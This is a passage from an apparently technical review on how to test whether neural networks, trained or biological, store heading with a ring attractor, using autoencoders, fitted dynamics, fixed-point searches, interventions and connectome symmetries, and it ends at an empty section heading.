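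The test must also last longer than a network can hold a signal without an attractor. A chain of units can hold a signal by passing it along, for a time roughly equal to the number of units multiplied by their time constant. For 100 units with a time constant of 250 milliseconds, that is about 25 seconds, or half as long if the network needs separate chains for the sine and the cosine. The trials of Cueva and colleagues were no longer than that. They supplied the heading only at the start, so a network that only relayed its current input would have failed, but persistence to the end of a trial does not by itself exclude a chain. The bump's reappearance after Cueva and colleagues restored the compass units' connections is better evidence against a chain, which cannot regenerate a signal it has lost.

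In an animal, the recorded cells might also be relaying the output of an attractor elsewhere in the brain, and their bump would then persist without sensory input. Khona and Fiete suggest pushing the cells into a new state and checking whether that state lasts after the push ends. Kim and colleagues did this in flies, using lasers.

### Why sparse autoencoders may split a heading into pieces

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to reconstruct another network's activity vectors. It expresses each vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary, and gives each latent a strength of zero or more. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that favours using few or weak latents. Researchers interpret each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. The method is popular for language models and fits best when each concept corresponds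 to one direction that is either present or absent.

A heading varies continuously around a circle, so it does not fit this description. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an autoencoder can represent such a shape, called capture and tiling. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the whole shape, whereas in tiling each latent responds to only one part of it. Capture would be more useful for a ring attractor, because a few latents would change together as the heading changed.

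The penalty often favours tiling. Suppose the activity lies on a circle of radius 1, the dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced latents, and the autoencoder rebuilds every point exactly from the two nearest ones. A point that lies directly along a latent needs a total strength of 1, and a point between two latents needs more. Averaged over the circle, the total is

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

The penalty is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. It falls as more latents divide the circle into smaller pieces, even though the reconstruction is perfect in all three cases.

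Real autoencoders behave similarly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained them on points from a circle. Larger dictionaries divided the circle into more, smaller arcs, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. The number of "features" therefore reflected the size of the dictionary, not the circle. In a larger network, such splitting could also use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. In one of their simulations, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features because a single continuous feature took up most of its capacity.

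Tiling stopped when Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle. They suggest that manifolds may cause few problems in practice if real activity varies this way. A ring attractor is probably one of the harder cases, because its nonlinearity keeps the bump's height nearly constant.

Bhalla and colleagues found that autoencoders often mix the two solutions. In synthetic tests with 512 latents, capture worked best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the shapes broke into unrelated pieces, and with many more, redundant latents responded to the same points. They also studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B, in which the days of the week lie on a loop. Autoencoders trained on it divided some parts of a continuous concept more finely than necessary and represented other parts several times over. Changing a single latent can then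 push the activity off the curve instead of moving it to a neighbouring value.

Bhalla and colleagues recovered the original shapes in the synthetic tests by grouping latents that tended to be active together or to exclude one another. They consider this method unreliable for real models, where some latents respond to several unrelated things.

These experiments used synthetic shapes and networks trained on language or images, so tiling is only a prediction for heading networks. If it holds, the output would resemble a list of compass units, with one latent for headings near north, another for headings near northeast, and so on. Each entry could be accurate, but an analyst would still have to discover that the entries form a ring. Even an ideal result would not solve the relay problem, because a standard sparse autoencoder processes each activity vector separately and has no information about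 how one follows another.

### Fitting a model of the dynamics

Dynamical models use the order of events. Researchers fit equations to recorded sequences of activity, sometimes including the inputs, to predict each state from the one before. They can then search the fitted equations for stable states. For a ring attractor, the equations should contain a loop of stable or very slowly drifting states that does not depend on a heading signal, and a turning signal should move the state around that loop.

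*Variational online learning of neural dynamics* (2017) fitted a dynamical model to a simulated ring attractor. The fitted equations correctly pulled states towards the ring, but a numerical search found separate fixed points along it rather than a continuous line of them. This error is less serious than it seems. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) explains that almost any small change to a ring attractor has a similar effect but leaves the ring-shaped path largely intact.

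Geadah, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Neural Activity with Conditionally Linear Dynamical Systems*, tested their method on a synthetic head-direction system whose parameters they had chosen themselves. Their models are linear at any one heading, but the coefficients can change smoothly as the heading changes:

$$x_{t+1} = A(\theta_t)\,x_t + b(\theta_t) + \text{noise}$$

The state $x_t$ has two components. Geadah and colleagues set $b(\theta)$ to the point on a circle at angle $\theta$. They chose $A(\theta)$ to remove any displacement towards or away from the centre in one step and to multiply any displacement along the circle by $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. They simulated recordings from ten neurons with bump-shaped tuning. Each trial lasted 100 steps, and the heading changed at each step by a random amount, typically about 29 degrees.

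The method recovered $A(\theta)$ and $b(\theta)$ accurately, and the fitted model's fixed points formed a ring that lay on top of the true one. It also used the other neurons to reconstruct the activity of a neuron left out of the test data, with an $R^2$ of 0.86.

This success depended on favourable assumptions. The synthetic data came from the same family of models that Geadah and colleagues fitted to it. The method received the true heading at every step and, in the main test, the correct mapping from the state to the neurons. When they fitted this mapping as well, they could recover it only up to a change of coordinates, and narrow tuning curves made the task harder.

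The equations also show that this system differs from the ring attractors described earlier. At any one heading it has a single stable state, $b(\theta)$. If the simulated mouse keeps facing north and something pushes the state eastwards, the state returns to north, slowly if $\epsilon$ is small. The ring appears only when the supplied heading runs through all its values. A relay can be written in the same form and would also produce a ring of fixed points, even if the fit were perfect. To distinguish a relay from an attractor, one could push the state along the ring while holding the heading constant. The displacement should persist in an attractor that receives no heading signal and shrink in a relay.

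Geadah and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from the mouse thalamus and again found a ring of fixed points. At each heading, the fitted state returned to a single point instead of staying where it had been pushed. Both a relay and a ring attractor that visual landmarks keep correcting would behave this way, so the fit does not show which one the mouse has. The synthetic test is good evidence that the method can recover the parameters of a system of the right kind, but it does not test whether the method can detect a self-sustaining heading memory.

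### Attractors that the original network lacks

A model can also reproduce recordings almost perfectly and still contain the wrong mechanism. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two simulated networks that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, which stores a running total as a position along a line of stable states. The other was a chain, which passes activity from one stage to the next and has no line of stable states. Qian and colleagues recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each network and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

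Both fitted models matched the recorded activity very well and contained a line attractor, but in the model of the chain it was an artefact. Earlier researchers had measured the strength of a line attractor as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a model's two longest timescales, and treated a score above 1 as evidence that the model had one. In a shorter version of the work, *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (2024), the real line attractor scored 6.67 and the spurious one 6.13. A score of 6.13 means that the slowest pattern in the model of the chain lasted about 70 times as long as the next slowest, although the chain itself had no such slow pattern.

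The error arises because a chain must pass a signal through many units to hold it for long. A model with five variables has too few stages, so it can fit slow activity only by sustaining it through feedback. Qian and colleagues found related errors in nonlinear networks, where the fitted models contained additional stable points or repeating cycles.

The fitted models were more likely to show a false attractor than to miss a real one. When the original was a linear network with symmetric connections, the fit did not produce a false attractor, and it recovered a real line attractor even from a small sample of neurons. An attractor in a fitted model is therefore weaker evidence of one in the original network than it appears, and the absence of one may be more informative. These experiments concerned line attractors, but the same reasoning should apply to a ring attractor that stores heading.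 Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, which removes the problem of missing neurons, but they may reintroduce it if they compress the activity into a few variables before fitting the model.

Fitted models can also represent input-driven activity as memory sustained by internal feedback. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish in which one group of neurons drives another. The best-scoring unconstrained model largely missed this connection and relied on false feedback within the receiving group. A second model, given a map of the possible connections between the groups but not their strengths, recovered the correct pattern of signs and strengths.

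Another remedy is to disturb the network while recording it. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) simulated three explanations of decision-making that can produce recordings that look the same: activity that decays unless input drives it, a line attractor, and a system with two stable states. The researchers repeatedly forced the hidden variables to new values and included these interventions in the training data. A nonlinear model trained on this data recovered the dynamics of all three. A linear model trained on the same interventions recovered the first two but merged the third system's two stable states into one, because no linear model can represent both.

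## Finding stable states and testing them by intervention

Recorded activity contains only the states that a network visited. A researcher who has the trained network also has its equations, so they can calculate where its activity would settle. They can also change the activity and watch what happens.

### The search for fixed points

A fixed point is a state in which no unit's activity changes. Running the network until it settles finds the stable ones but misses saddles, which attract activity from some directions and repel it in others. (A ball on a mountain pass rolls back if someone pushes it towards either peak, and rolls away if they push it towards either valley.) Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a search that finds both. They write the network's equation as $dx/dt = F(x)$, where $F(x)$ lists the rate of change of every unit, and define

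$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2$$

This is half the squared speed at which the state changes. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else, so a standard minimisation program can look for fixed points:

1. Run the network on its task and pick many states from its activity as starting points.
2. From each starting point, adjust the state in small steps that lower $q$.
3. Keep the states where $q$ is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is below a chosen cutoff as slow points.
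4. At each of these points, compute the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on the rate of change of every other unit.

For the heading network of Cueva and colleagues, the entries of the Jacobian are

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(W^{\text{rec}}_{ij}\, r'_j - [i=j]\right)$$

where $r'_j$ is the slope of unit $j$'s firing-rate curve at that point and $[i=j]$ is one on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of activity across the units. A small disturbance with that pattern grows or shrinks as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. With $\lambda = -4$ per second the disturbance fades with a time constant of 250 milliseconds, with $\lambda = 0$ it stays, and with a positive $\lambda$ it grows. (If $\lambda$ is complex, its real part determines this.)

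The results of fixed-point analysis depend on the inputs, which the researcher has to hold constant. In a heading network, any heading signal should be off, and the turning signal should be zero because a moving bump has no fixed point. The relay of the previous section then has a single fixed point, at zero activity, where all eigenvalues are $-1/\tau$. Fixed-point analysis can therefore distinguish the relay from a ring attractor, whereas tuning maps and persistent homology could not.

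Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three independent yes-or-no values. From 600 starting points they found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of values, and most of the others were saddles. To check that the network used a saddle when it switched between two memories, they varied the strength of the input that triggers the switch. As the input grew, the activity passed closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the new memory.

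### Perfect and imperfect rings

*Interpretable Nonlinear Dynamic Modeling of Neural Trajectories* (2016) reduces a ring attractor to two variables, the overall activity in the bump $r$ and the heading $\theta$:

$$\tau_r \frac{dr}{dt} = r_0 - r, \qquad \tau_\theta \frac{d\theta}{dt} = I(t)$$

Without a turning input $I$, every heading is a fixed point as long as $r = r_0$. One eigenvalue is $-1/\tau_r$, because the bump recovers its normal height, and the other is zero, because nothing restores the old heading. In a perfect ring attractor with $N$ units, the search should find a closed loop of fixed points. Each should have one zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector points along the loop, and $N-1$ clearly negative eigenvalues.

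An isolated fixed point can also have an eigenvalue near zero, so the evidence needs to include the loop. Eigenvalues can underestimate how long a network remembers. In the 100-unit chain of the previous section, every eigenvalue is $-1/\tau$, which suggests a memory of a quarter of a second, but the chain's memory lasts 25 seconds. The search would still correctly find no loop in this chain.

Almost no trained ring will be perfect. Consider again the ring whose gain is 1 for the north–south part of the bump and 0.99 for the east–west part, and suppose a nonlinearity keeps the bump's height constant. If $\varphi$ is the heading measured from north, it drifts according to

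$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -\frac{0.005}{\tau}\sin 2\varphi$$

The continuous loop of fixed points has become four fixed points. North and south are stable, while east and west are saddles. With $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, the eigenvalue along the loop is $-0.04$ per second at north and $+0.04$ per second at east, while disturbances that distort the bump have eigenvalues of about $-4$ per second. The drift peaks at 1.15 degrees per second, halfway between neighbouring fixed points.

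The search result for this ring depends on the cutoff for $q$. With 100 units, a bump of height 1 and time in units of $\tau$, $q$ equals $0.000625\sin^2 2\varphi$ along the loop. A cutoff of 0.001 returns the whole ring. A cutoff of 0.0001, which Sussillo and Barak used in one of their examples, returns four arcs, each about 24 degrees wide, and a cutoff near zero returns four points. For the same drift, $q$ grows with the number of units, so a cutoff that suits one network may not suit a larger one. Drift in degrees per second would be easier to compare across networks.

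Sussillo and Barak found the same situation in a network of 100 units trained to output the average of the last two input pulses. The task requires remembering two continuous values, which an engineer might store on a plane of fixed points. Their search found only two true fixed points, but these lay among many slow points that formed a two-dimensional sheet. Every slow point had two eigenvalues near zero, and all its other eigenvalues corresponded to rapid decay. The drift across the sheet was so slow that they had to run the network for 1,000 seconds to trace it, whereas a trial took about 30 seconds.

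They then replaced the network with a patchwork of linear systems, one for each slow point, that reproduced its responses to new pulses fairly accurately. The slow points therefore explained most of the computation. Linear approximations become less reliable further from the point around which they are computed. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends them with spectral submanifolds, which are curved surfaces that start out along the eigenvectors of a fixed point and attract nearby activity. Motion on such a surface gives a nonlinear model with few variables.

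### Why a damaged ring leaves a slow loop

Sussillo and Barak also added random noise to the weights of the averaging network. The sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, but the drift on it became faster. They offered no explanation, but *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) provides one based on a theorem by Fenichel.

A small change in the weights adds a small extra flow at every state. The strong pull back towards the loop balances the part of this flow that points away from the loop after the activity has moved only a short distance, but nothing opposes the part along the loop, so the activity drifts. By the theorem, if the pull towards the loop is clearly faster than any motion along it, a closed loop still exists close to the old one after a small enough change. Activity that starts on the new loop stays on it, and the loop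 still attracts nearby activity. The damaged ring usually has stable points that alternate with saddles, as in the example above. Otherwise it has no resting point, and the bump moves slowly around the ring forever.

Ságodi and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight in the ring of six neurons that Noorman and colleagues had designed. The continuous ring broke up into between 2 and 12 fixed points, but the loop connecting them survived. Scaling the same pattern of noise up or down, within a range, did not change the number of points.

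They also proved a converse. Any attracting loop with slow motion on it can become an exact ring attractor through a change to the flow no larger than the fastest speed on the loop. This speed therefore measures how far a network is from a ring attractor, and it also limits the memory error:

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; t \times \text{fastest speed on the loop}$$

For the uneven ring above, the limit is 14 degrees after 12.5 seconds, the trial length Cueva and colleagues used. The drift equation gives an actual average error of 9 degrees at that time and 34 degrees after a minute. The error eventually approaches 45 degrees, as every heading settles at north or south. The limit is useless by then because it keeps growing after the error has levelled off.

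Ságodi and colleagues then trained networks of 64 to 256 units to track heading or remember a direction, using several nonlinearities and architectures. They ran each network without input for 16 times the trial length and kept the slow-moving parts of its activity. In the networks that had learned the task well, these parts formed a manifold that matched the circular variable, usually a ring with alternating stable points and saddles. One network trained to remember a direction had a slow torus instead, on which the activity kept cycling without changing the stored direction. In the two networks whose eigenvalues they plotted, one eigenvalue stayed near zero all the way around the ring and the next was well below it.

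These findings support the ring as a common solution, but the training favoured it. Ságodi and colleagues added noise to the units, which rewards networks that pull disturbed activity back, and they used a linear readout, which rules out some alternatives. Cueva and colleagues did both too, so it is reasonable to expect a slow loop in their network. A network trained without noise, or with a more flexible readout, might learn a different solution.

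### A few stable points, or a ring?

A tool might find four fixed points in a heading network when the reference answer is a ring attractor. If the tool analysed a model fitted to recordings, the points may be an artefact, as they were for the simulated ring attractor in the previous section. But the points are probably real if the tool searched the network's own equations, and in that case a report of a perfectly continuous ring would be wrong.

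Whether four points also describe the mechanism well depends on how long the network has to store a heading. In the uneven ring, the bump moves 9 degrees on average during a 12.5-second trial, so the network can still distinguish many more than two headings at the end, and "ring attractor" is a good description. Over ten minutes, it could distinguish only north from south, so "two stable headings" is a good description of its long-run behavior.

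Performance on the training task may not reveal how many fixed points a network has. Ságodi and colleagues found networks that did equally well for the length of a trial but had different numbers of fixed points, and their performance diverged when the memory had to last longer. A fair scoring rule would therefore require a method to report the loop, the fastest drift along it and the stable points, and would compare the drift with the error that the task allows. A score based only on the number of fixed points would class networks with 4 and 12 points as different mechanisms, even if both track heading in the same way throughout every trial.

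### Comparing two networks' dynamics

Instead of looking for particular states, a researcher could ask whether two networks follow the same rule of motion. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) for this purpose. The method combines each recorded state with several earlier ones into a longer list, then fits a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. It does this for both networks and measures how well a rotation or reflection can turn one matrix, $A_y$, into the other, $A_x$:

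$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\, \|A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\|$$

Here $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. Ostrow and colleagues also use a version that expresses the distance as an angle between 0 and $\pi$.

Two tests on a simulated ring attractor evaluated the distance measure. The first sharpened the bump by passing the activity through an increasingly steep curve, which bends the loop into more dimensions but leaves the underlying dynamics unchanged. The distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. The second test removed neurons until the ring became a curved line with two ends. The distance from a line stayed near zero for other lines and jumped to almost $\pi/2$ once the network was close to a complete ring.

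DSA can therefore detect whether a simulated attractor closes into a loop. These tests did not compare different circuits that implement the same ring, such as the Skaggs and Hahnloser designs. A small DSA distance between such circuits would not be surprising. In the sharpening test, the bump rotated at a nearly constant speed, so the data came from a moving bump rather than a stored heading.

Another DSA experiment is closer to the relay problem. It compared three simulated systems: a line attractor, a system with two stable states, and a system with one. The inputs were chosen so that the average activity looked the same in all three. DSA still separated them almost perfectly, because the effects of noise last longer in some systems than in others. A ring attractor and a relay differ in the same way, so DSA might also distinguish those two.

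*Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version of the method for large comparisons, and states that a high similarity score means that a trained network implements the same computational mechanism as the brain. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, dispute this kind of inference. Two systems are conjugate if relabelling the states of one turns its rule of motion into the other's. Godara and colleagues showed that two systems can be conjugate without being related by a rotation, and vice versa. The distance between two networks, whether small or large, therefore does not settle whether they compute in the same way.

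In one test, they took a simple rule that pulls a number between 0 and 1 towards one half, and relabelled the numbers with increasingly wavy curves. The dynamics stayed the same, but the rescaled DSA distance rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. Their alternative, which allows only alignments that come from an actual relabelling, stayed below about 0.08. It had an advantage because the family of curves they gave it included the correct one. They tested one-dimensional systems but no ring attractors, so it is uncertain how often the problem would arise for heading networks.

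Ostrow and colleagues noted that $C$ could be any invertible matrix if only conjugacy matters. This would help identify equivalent systems that look different, but would make false matches even more likely. Strict conjugacy also seems too demanding for heading networks. Conjugate systems must have the same number of fixed points, so a perfect ring and a slightly damaged one are never conjugate, however similarly they behave during a trial.

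### Copying a heading from one trial to another

These methods describe how activity changes. To find out which units hold the heading, a researcher has to intervene on particular units. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of chosen units from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes accordingly. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to small recurrent networks that read a sequence of symbols. After the copy, the network reads an ending that both sequences share, which shows whether it can keep computing with the copied activity.

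For a heading network, let one trial rest at 30 degrees and another at 120. Copy the compass units' activity from the 120-degree trial into the 30-degree trial, leave the other units alone, wait, and then turn the agent 40 degrees counterclockwise. (Angles increase counterclockwise.)

The cosine ring described earlier gives numerical predictions. Let $C$ be an arrow that points to the heading of the compass bump and is as long as the bump is high, and let $S$ be the same for the shifter bumps. Earlier calculations assumed that the shifters copy the compass instantly. Here they need time $\tau$ to follow it:

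$$\tau\frac{dC}{dt} = -C + g_0 C + aS, \qquad \tau\frac{dS}{dt} = -S + C$$

The compass units' gain among themselves is $g_0$, and $a = 1-g_0$ is the support that returns through the shifters. While the agent is still, the sum $C + aS$ never changes, so both arrows settle at

$$\frac{C_0 + aS_0}{1+a}$$

where $C_0$ and $S_0$ are the arrows just after the copy. They point to 120 and 30 degrees, so the final heading is $120 - \arctan a$ degrees. With the weak shifters of the earlier example, $a$ is 0.14 and the heading settles at 112 degrees. If the compass units have no connections among themselves, $a$ is 1 and it settles at 75.

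| Mechanism | Compass bump just after the copy | Readout after about a second | Readout after the 40-degree turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compass units mostly hold the heading themselves | 120 | 112 | 152 |
| Compass and shifter units hold it through a shared loop | 120 | 75 | 115 |
| Compass units only display a heading that other units store | 120 | 30 | 70 |

The readout immediately after the copy would be a poor test because, if it depends mainly on compass units, it will jump to about 120 degrees in all three cases, even if those units store nothing. The delay and the later turn show whether the network has adopted the new heading. The two-ring design of Hahnloser and colleagues has no compass units to copy, so the researcher would have to copy both rings to be sure of moving the heading to 120 degrees.

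The bump in the network of Cueva and colleagues persisted when they cut off both classes of shifters, so their network should behave roughly as in the first row. The exact angles hold only for the linear ring. With strong inhibition, one of two conflicting bumps might suppress the other, as happened in the fly when a laser created a second bump.

Two control tests would make the result more convincing. Copying compass activity from another trial at 30 degrees should change nothing, and copying activity from the same number of randomly chosen units should move the heading less. Copying the activity of all the units should give a heading of 120 degrees, then 160 after the turn, whatever the mechanism, as long as no outside signal supplies the heading.

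### Pushing the activity off the ring and along it

An interchange test shows which units carry the heading, and small perturbations test whether the stored states form an attractor. If they do, activity that leaves the attractor should return to it, and activity on it should stay in place, as Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) describe in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*.

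In the cosine ring with $\tau = 250$ milliseconds, adding a pattern with two peaks pushes the state off the ring, and less than 2 percent of that push should remain after one second. Adding a sine pattern, which raises one side of the bump and lowers the other, pushes the state along the ring. If the sine pattern is 20 percent as high as the bump, the heading should shift by 11 degrees and stay there, apart from slow drift. In a relay with a constant heading signal, both pushes would fade equally fast.

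The size of the push also matters. If a ring had eight stable headings 45 degrees apart, a heading pushed 11 degrees from one of them would slowly return, while one pushed 30 degrees would move on to the next. A researcher who tried only one size could mistake this ring for a relay or a continuous attractor.

Pushing a single unit is also a weak test. In a ring of 100 units, suppose we raise one unit, 90 degrees from the peak, by the full height of the bump. The heading shifts by only about 1.1 degrees, and the unit itself soon loses 98 percent of the push. Anyone who watched only that unit would conclude that the disturbance had died out, and would miss the shift in heading.

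During sleep, activity can leave the ring without an experimenter pushing it off. Khona and Fiete show recordings from rodent head-direction cells during REM sleep in which activity stayed on the same ring as during waking and, when it strayed, flowed strongly back. This is evidence for an attractor in the rodent compass, although nobody controlled the size or direction of the disturbances.

Ságodi and colleagues give an example of a ring that looks stable when pushed in some directions but not in others. They built networks of ten neurons with a published method that places chosen fixed points on a circle and makes each of them attract activity from outside the circle. Activity pushed within the plane of the circle returned, but pushes a thousand times smaller in arbitrary directions typically sent it away from the ring. The states between the designed points might have been unstable, even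 though the points themselves were stable. Eigenvalues at a few points, or a plot of activity in two dimensions, could easily have missed this instability.

### What interventions cannot settle

Copying compass activity from 120 degrees into a network whose shifters are still at 30 creates a combination that the network never produces by itself. The network's response may then depend on connections that ordinary tracking doesn't use. Copying between trials with closer headings would reduce this risk. In the model above, the shifter bumps trail the compass bump by about 24 degrees when the agent turns at 100 degrees per second, so a copy between trials 20 degrees apart would stay close to states the network does produce. But the predicted differences between the mechanisms would also be smaller, and harder to measure in a noisy network.

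If two groups of units redundantly store the heading, removing either one may do no harm, so a researcher who lesions them one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Copying activity into a group can show that the group is sufficient to change the heading, but not that no smaller group would be enough.

He and colleagues measured the difference between these two kinds of claim in language models. A researcher can show that a small set of components is sufficient with one successful example, but showing that no smaller set is sufficient means ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of attention heads, components that move information between words, took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions per model. A heading network with 100 units has about 17 trillion possible groups of ten, so nobody could test each one. A convincing claim that a group is minimal would need further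 evidence, for example from the wiring.

They also criticised the common practice of treating the success rate on a batch of examples as the true rate. This practice accepted 38 percent of claims that were false by half a percentage point when it used 100 examples, and 16 percent when it used 2,000. Their statistical tests avoid most of these errors, but need more interventions the closer the true success rate is to the threshold. An interchange test on a heading network should therefore cover many pairs of headings, and the researcher should decide in advance how close the final readout has to be to the prediction.

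Recording only some of the units adds uncertainty about the mechanism. He and colleagues proved that small networks with different mechanisms can produce identical recordings when some units are unrecorded, and that directly setting one of those units can distinguish the networks.

A readout of 75 degrees in the interchange test could mean that compass and shifter units share one memory, as in the table. It could also mean that the compass units store one heading, another group independently stores a second, and the readout averages the two. After the 40-degree turn, the readout would be 115 degrees in either network, so the researcher would have to look at the bumps themselves. In the shared loop, both bumps would have moved to 115 degrees, while in the network with separate memories, one would be at 160 and the other at 70.

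## Working out function from a wiring diagram

Fixed-point searches and interchange tests require running the network. A tool that works from the weights alone uses only a table of connection strengths, which in the classical model describes a symmetric ring.

The fly's measured wiring is less regular. Biswas and colleagues divided the EPG neurons into eight compartments around the ring, some with four neurons and others with five, and the synapse counts between compartments are only approximately symmetric. In the linear ring described earlier, a 1 percent difference in gain between the north–south and east–west parts of the bump eventually pulled almost every heading to north or south. The fly's neurons still encode heading much more finely than the 45 degrees between compartments, even though its irregular wiring should make the compass work badly.

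### Putting the units in order

A weight table lists units in an arbitrary order, which can hide even a perfect ring. In an ideal compass, the wiring stays the same if all neurons of each type move around the ring by the same number of places. *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes* looks for this pattern between EPG and PEN neurons in the hemibrain, a connectome of one fly's central brain. The pattern is not visible in the unsorted table. Sorting by cell type reveals differences between the types, but the ring appears only after sorting the neurons within each type by preferred heading. For their trained network, Cueva and colleagues got the preferred headings from the units' activity. A tool with only the weights would not have that activity.

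In an ideal ring, however, the weights themselves contain the order. The cosine weights satisfy

$$\sum_j W_{ij}\cos\theta_j = g\cos\theta_i, \qquad \sum_j W_{ij}\sin\theta_j = g\sin\theta_i$$

so the cosine and sine patterns are both eigenvectors of the weight matrix, with the same eigenvalue $g$. All other eigenvalues are zero. A computer can find these two patterns in a shuffled table without knowing any angles. If it then plots each unit with its values in the two patterns as coordinates, the units fall on a circle in the right order. The plot cannot show which unit stands for north or which way round is clockwise.

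A similar approach works on real wiring. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* placed EPG neurons around the compass using only their connections, putting neurons with similar connections close together. It then placed the other cell types according to their EPG partners. In two flies with independent anatomical labels, the agreement between the inferred and labelled positions was 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.24 to 0.55 for shuffled controls. The researchers knew in advance which neurons belonged to the compass and what type each one was. A trained network has no such labels, so a tool would have to find the relevant units first.

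### Copies that hide the symmetry

Wiring can also look irregular because several units share one job. Suppose we replace unit $j$ of a ring with two copies that receive exactly the same inputs as the original. One copy gets 70 percent of each outgoing weight and the other gets 30 percent. The copies have the same firing rate $r_j$, so every other unit $i$ still receives

$$0.7\,W_{ij}\,r_j + 0.3\,W_{ij}\,r_j = W_{ij}\,r_j$$

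The smallest cosine ring has three units, A, B and C, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. With $g = 1$, each has a weight of 0.667 onto itself and −0.333 onto the other two. Splitting A into A1 and A2 gives these weights:

| To | From A1 | From A2 | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.467 | 0.200 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| A2 | 0.467 | 0.200 | −0.333 | −0.333 |
| B | −0.233 | −0.100 | 0.667 | −0.333 |
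| C | −0.233 | −0.100 | −0.333 | 0.667 |

When a bump of height 1 peaks at A, A's activity is 1 and the activity of B and C is −0.5. In the original ring, B receives −0.333 from A, −0.333 from itself and 0.167 from C, for a total of −0.5. After the split, B receives −0.233 from A1 and −0.1 from A2 instead of −0.333 from A, so the total is still −0.5. If noise makes the activity of the two copies differ, the difference shrinks to 37 percent of its initial size within one time constant, because both copies receive the same input.

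The equation above makes no assumption about how firing rates depend on input, so cloning also works in nonlinear networks. Cloning every unit, with different numbers of copies and different shares, turns a symmetric ring into a table with no obvious pattern. The shares can differ between targets, as long as they add up to one for each target and are not so extreme that the copies' activity diverges. With shares of 1.5 and −0.5, one copy inhibits the units that the other excites, which a unit in a trained network could do but a neuron that only excites could not.

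Neuroscientists who analysed several fly connectomes found evidence of duplicated units whose connections hide a symmetry, so the fly's uneven wiring is compatible with a ring attractor.

Cloning is a serious problem for any tool that compares weights entry by entry. A second network that splits A evenly has weights of −0.167 from each copy to B. One of these connections is 29 percent weaker than in the table above and the other is 67 percent stronger, although the two networks behave identically. If the tool added up the weights from each group of copies, both networks would match the original ring exactly, but it would have to identify the groups first. That is easy here because A1 and A2 have identical rows, but copies in a trained network or a connectome would be only approximately alike, so someone would have to decide how similar two units must be to count as one.

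The eigenvectors are more useful here than the individual entries. The split network still has two eigenvalues of exactly 1, and the rest are zero. In a plot of the two corresponding eigenvectors against each other, A1 and A2 land on the same point, and the units still form a loop in the right order, although it may look squashed.

### Irregular cells in the mouse

Cloning starts with a perfect ring and hides it, whereas *Symmetries and Continuous Attractors in Disordered Neural Circuits* (Clark, Abbott and Sompolinsky, 2025) starts with irregular data. In the classical ring model, all head-direction cells have the same tuning curve, shifted to different preferred headings. Tuning curves in the mouse differ considerably from cell to cell, so the mouse's head-direction system seems to violate the model's assumptions.

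Clark and colleagues built recurrent networks directly from these measured curves, and the networks had an almost continuous ring of stable states. They then devised a statistical method for generating similarly varied curves, which let them analyse very large networks mathematically. In the large-network limit, the networks became equivalent to a classical ring with local excitation and longer-range inhibition. The individual weights looked disordered, but the symmetry still appeared as groups of equal eigenvalues. Clark and colleagues suggest looking for such groups in connectomes.

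In the uneven ring described earlier, the north–south and east–west gains are two eigenvalues that should have been equal, and the difference between them makes the heading drift. A tool could therefore use the size of that difference to estimate how well the wiring would hold a heading.

However, a pair of equal eigenvalues does not prove that the network is a ring. Two unconnected units that excite only themselves, with the same strength, also have equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of the full table also do not account for the nonlinearity. In the six-neuron ring of Noorman and colleagues with $g = 2$, the full table has a pair of eigenvalues at 2, which suggests runaway growth, but the active half of the ring holds the bump with a gain of exactly one.

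Clark and colleagues show that the mouse's head-direction circuit could be a ring attractor even though its cells are irregularly tuned. This doesn't establish that the circuit is one, because they built their networks to reproduce the recorded tuning, and nobody can check the real circuit for the equal eigenvalues without a rodent connectome.

### Rescaling whole cell types

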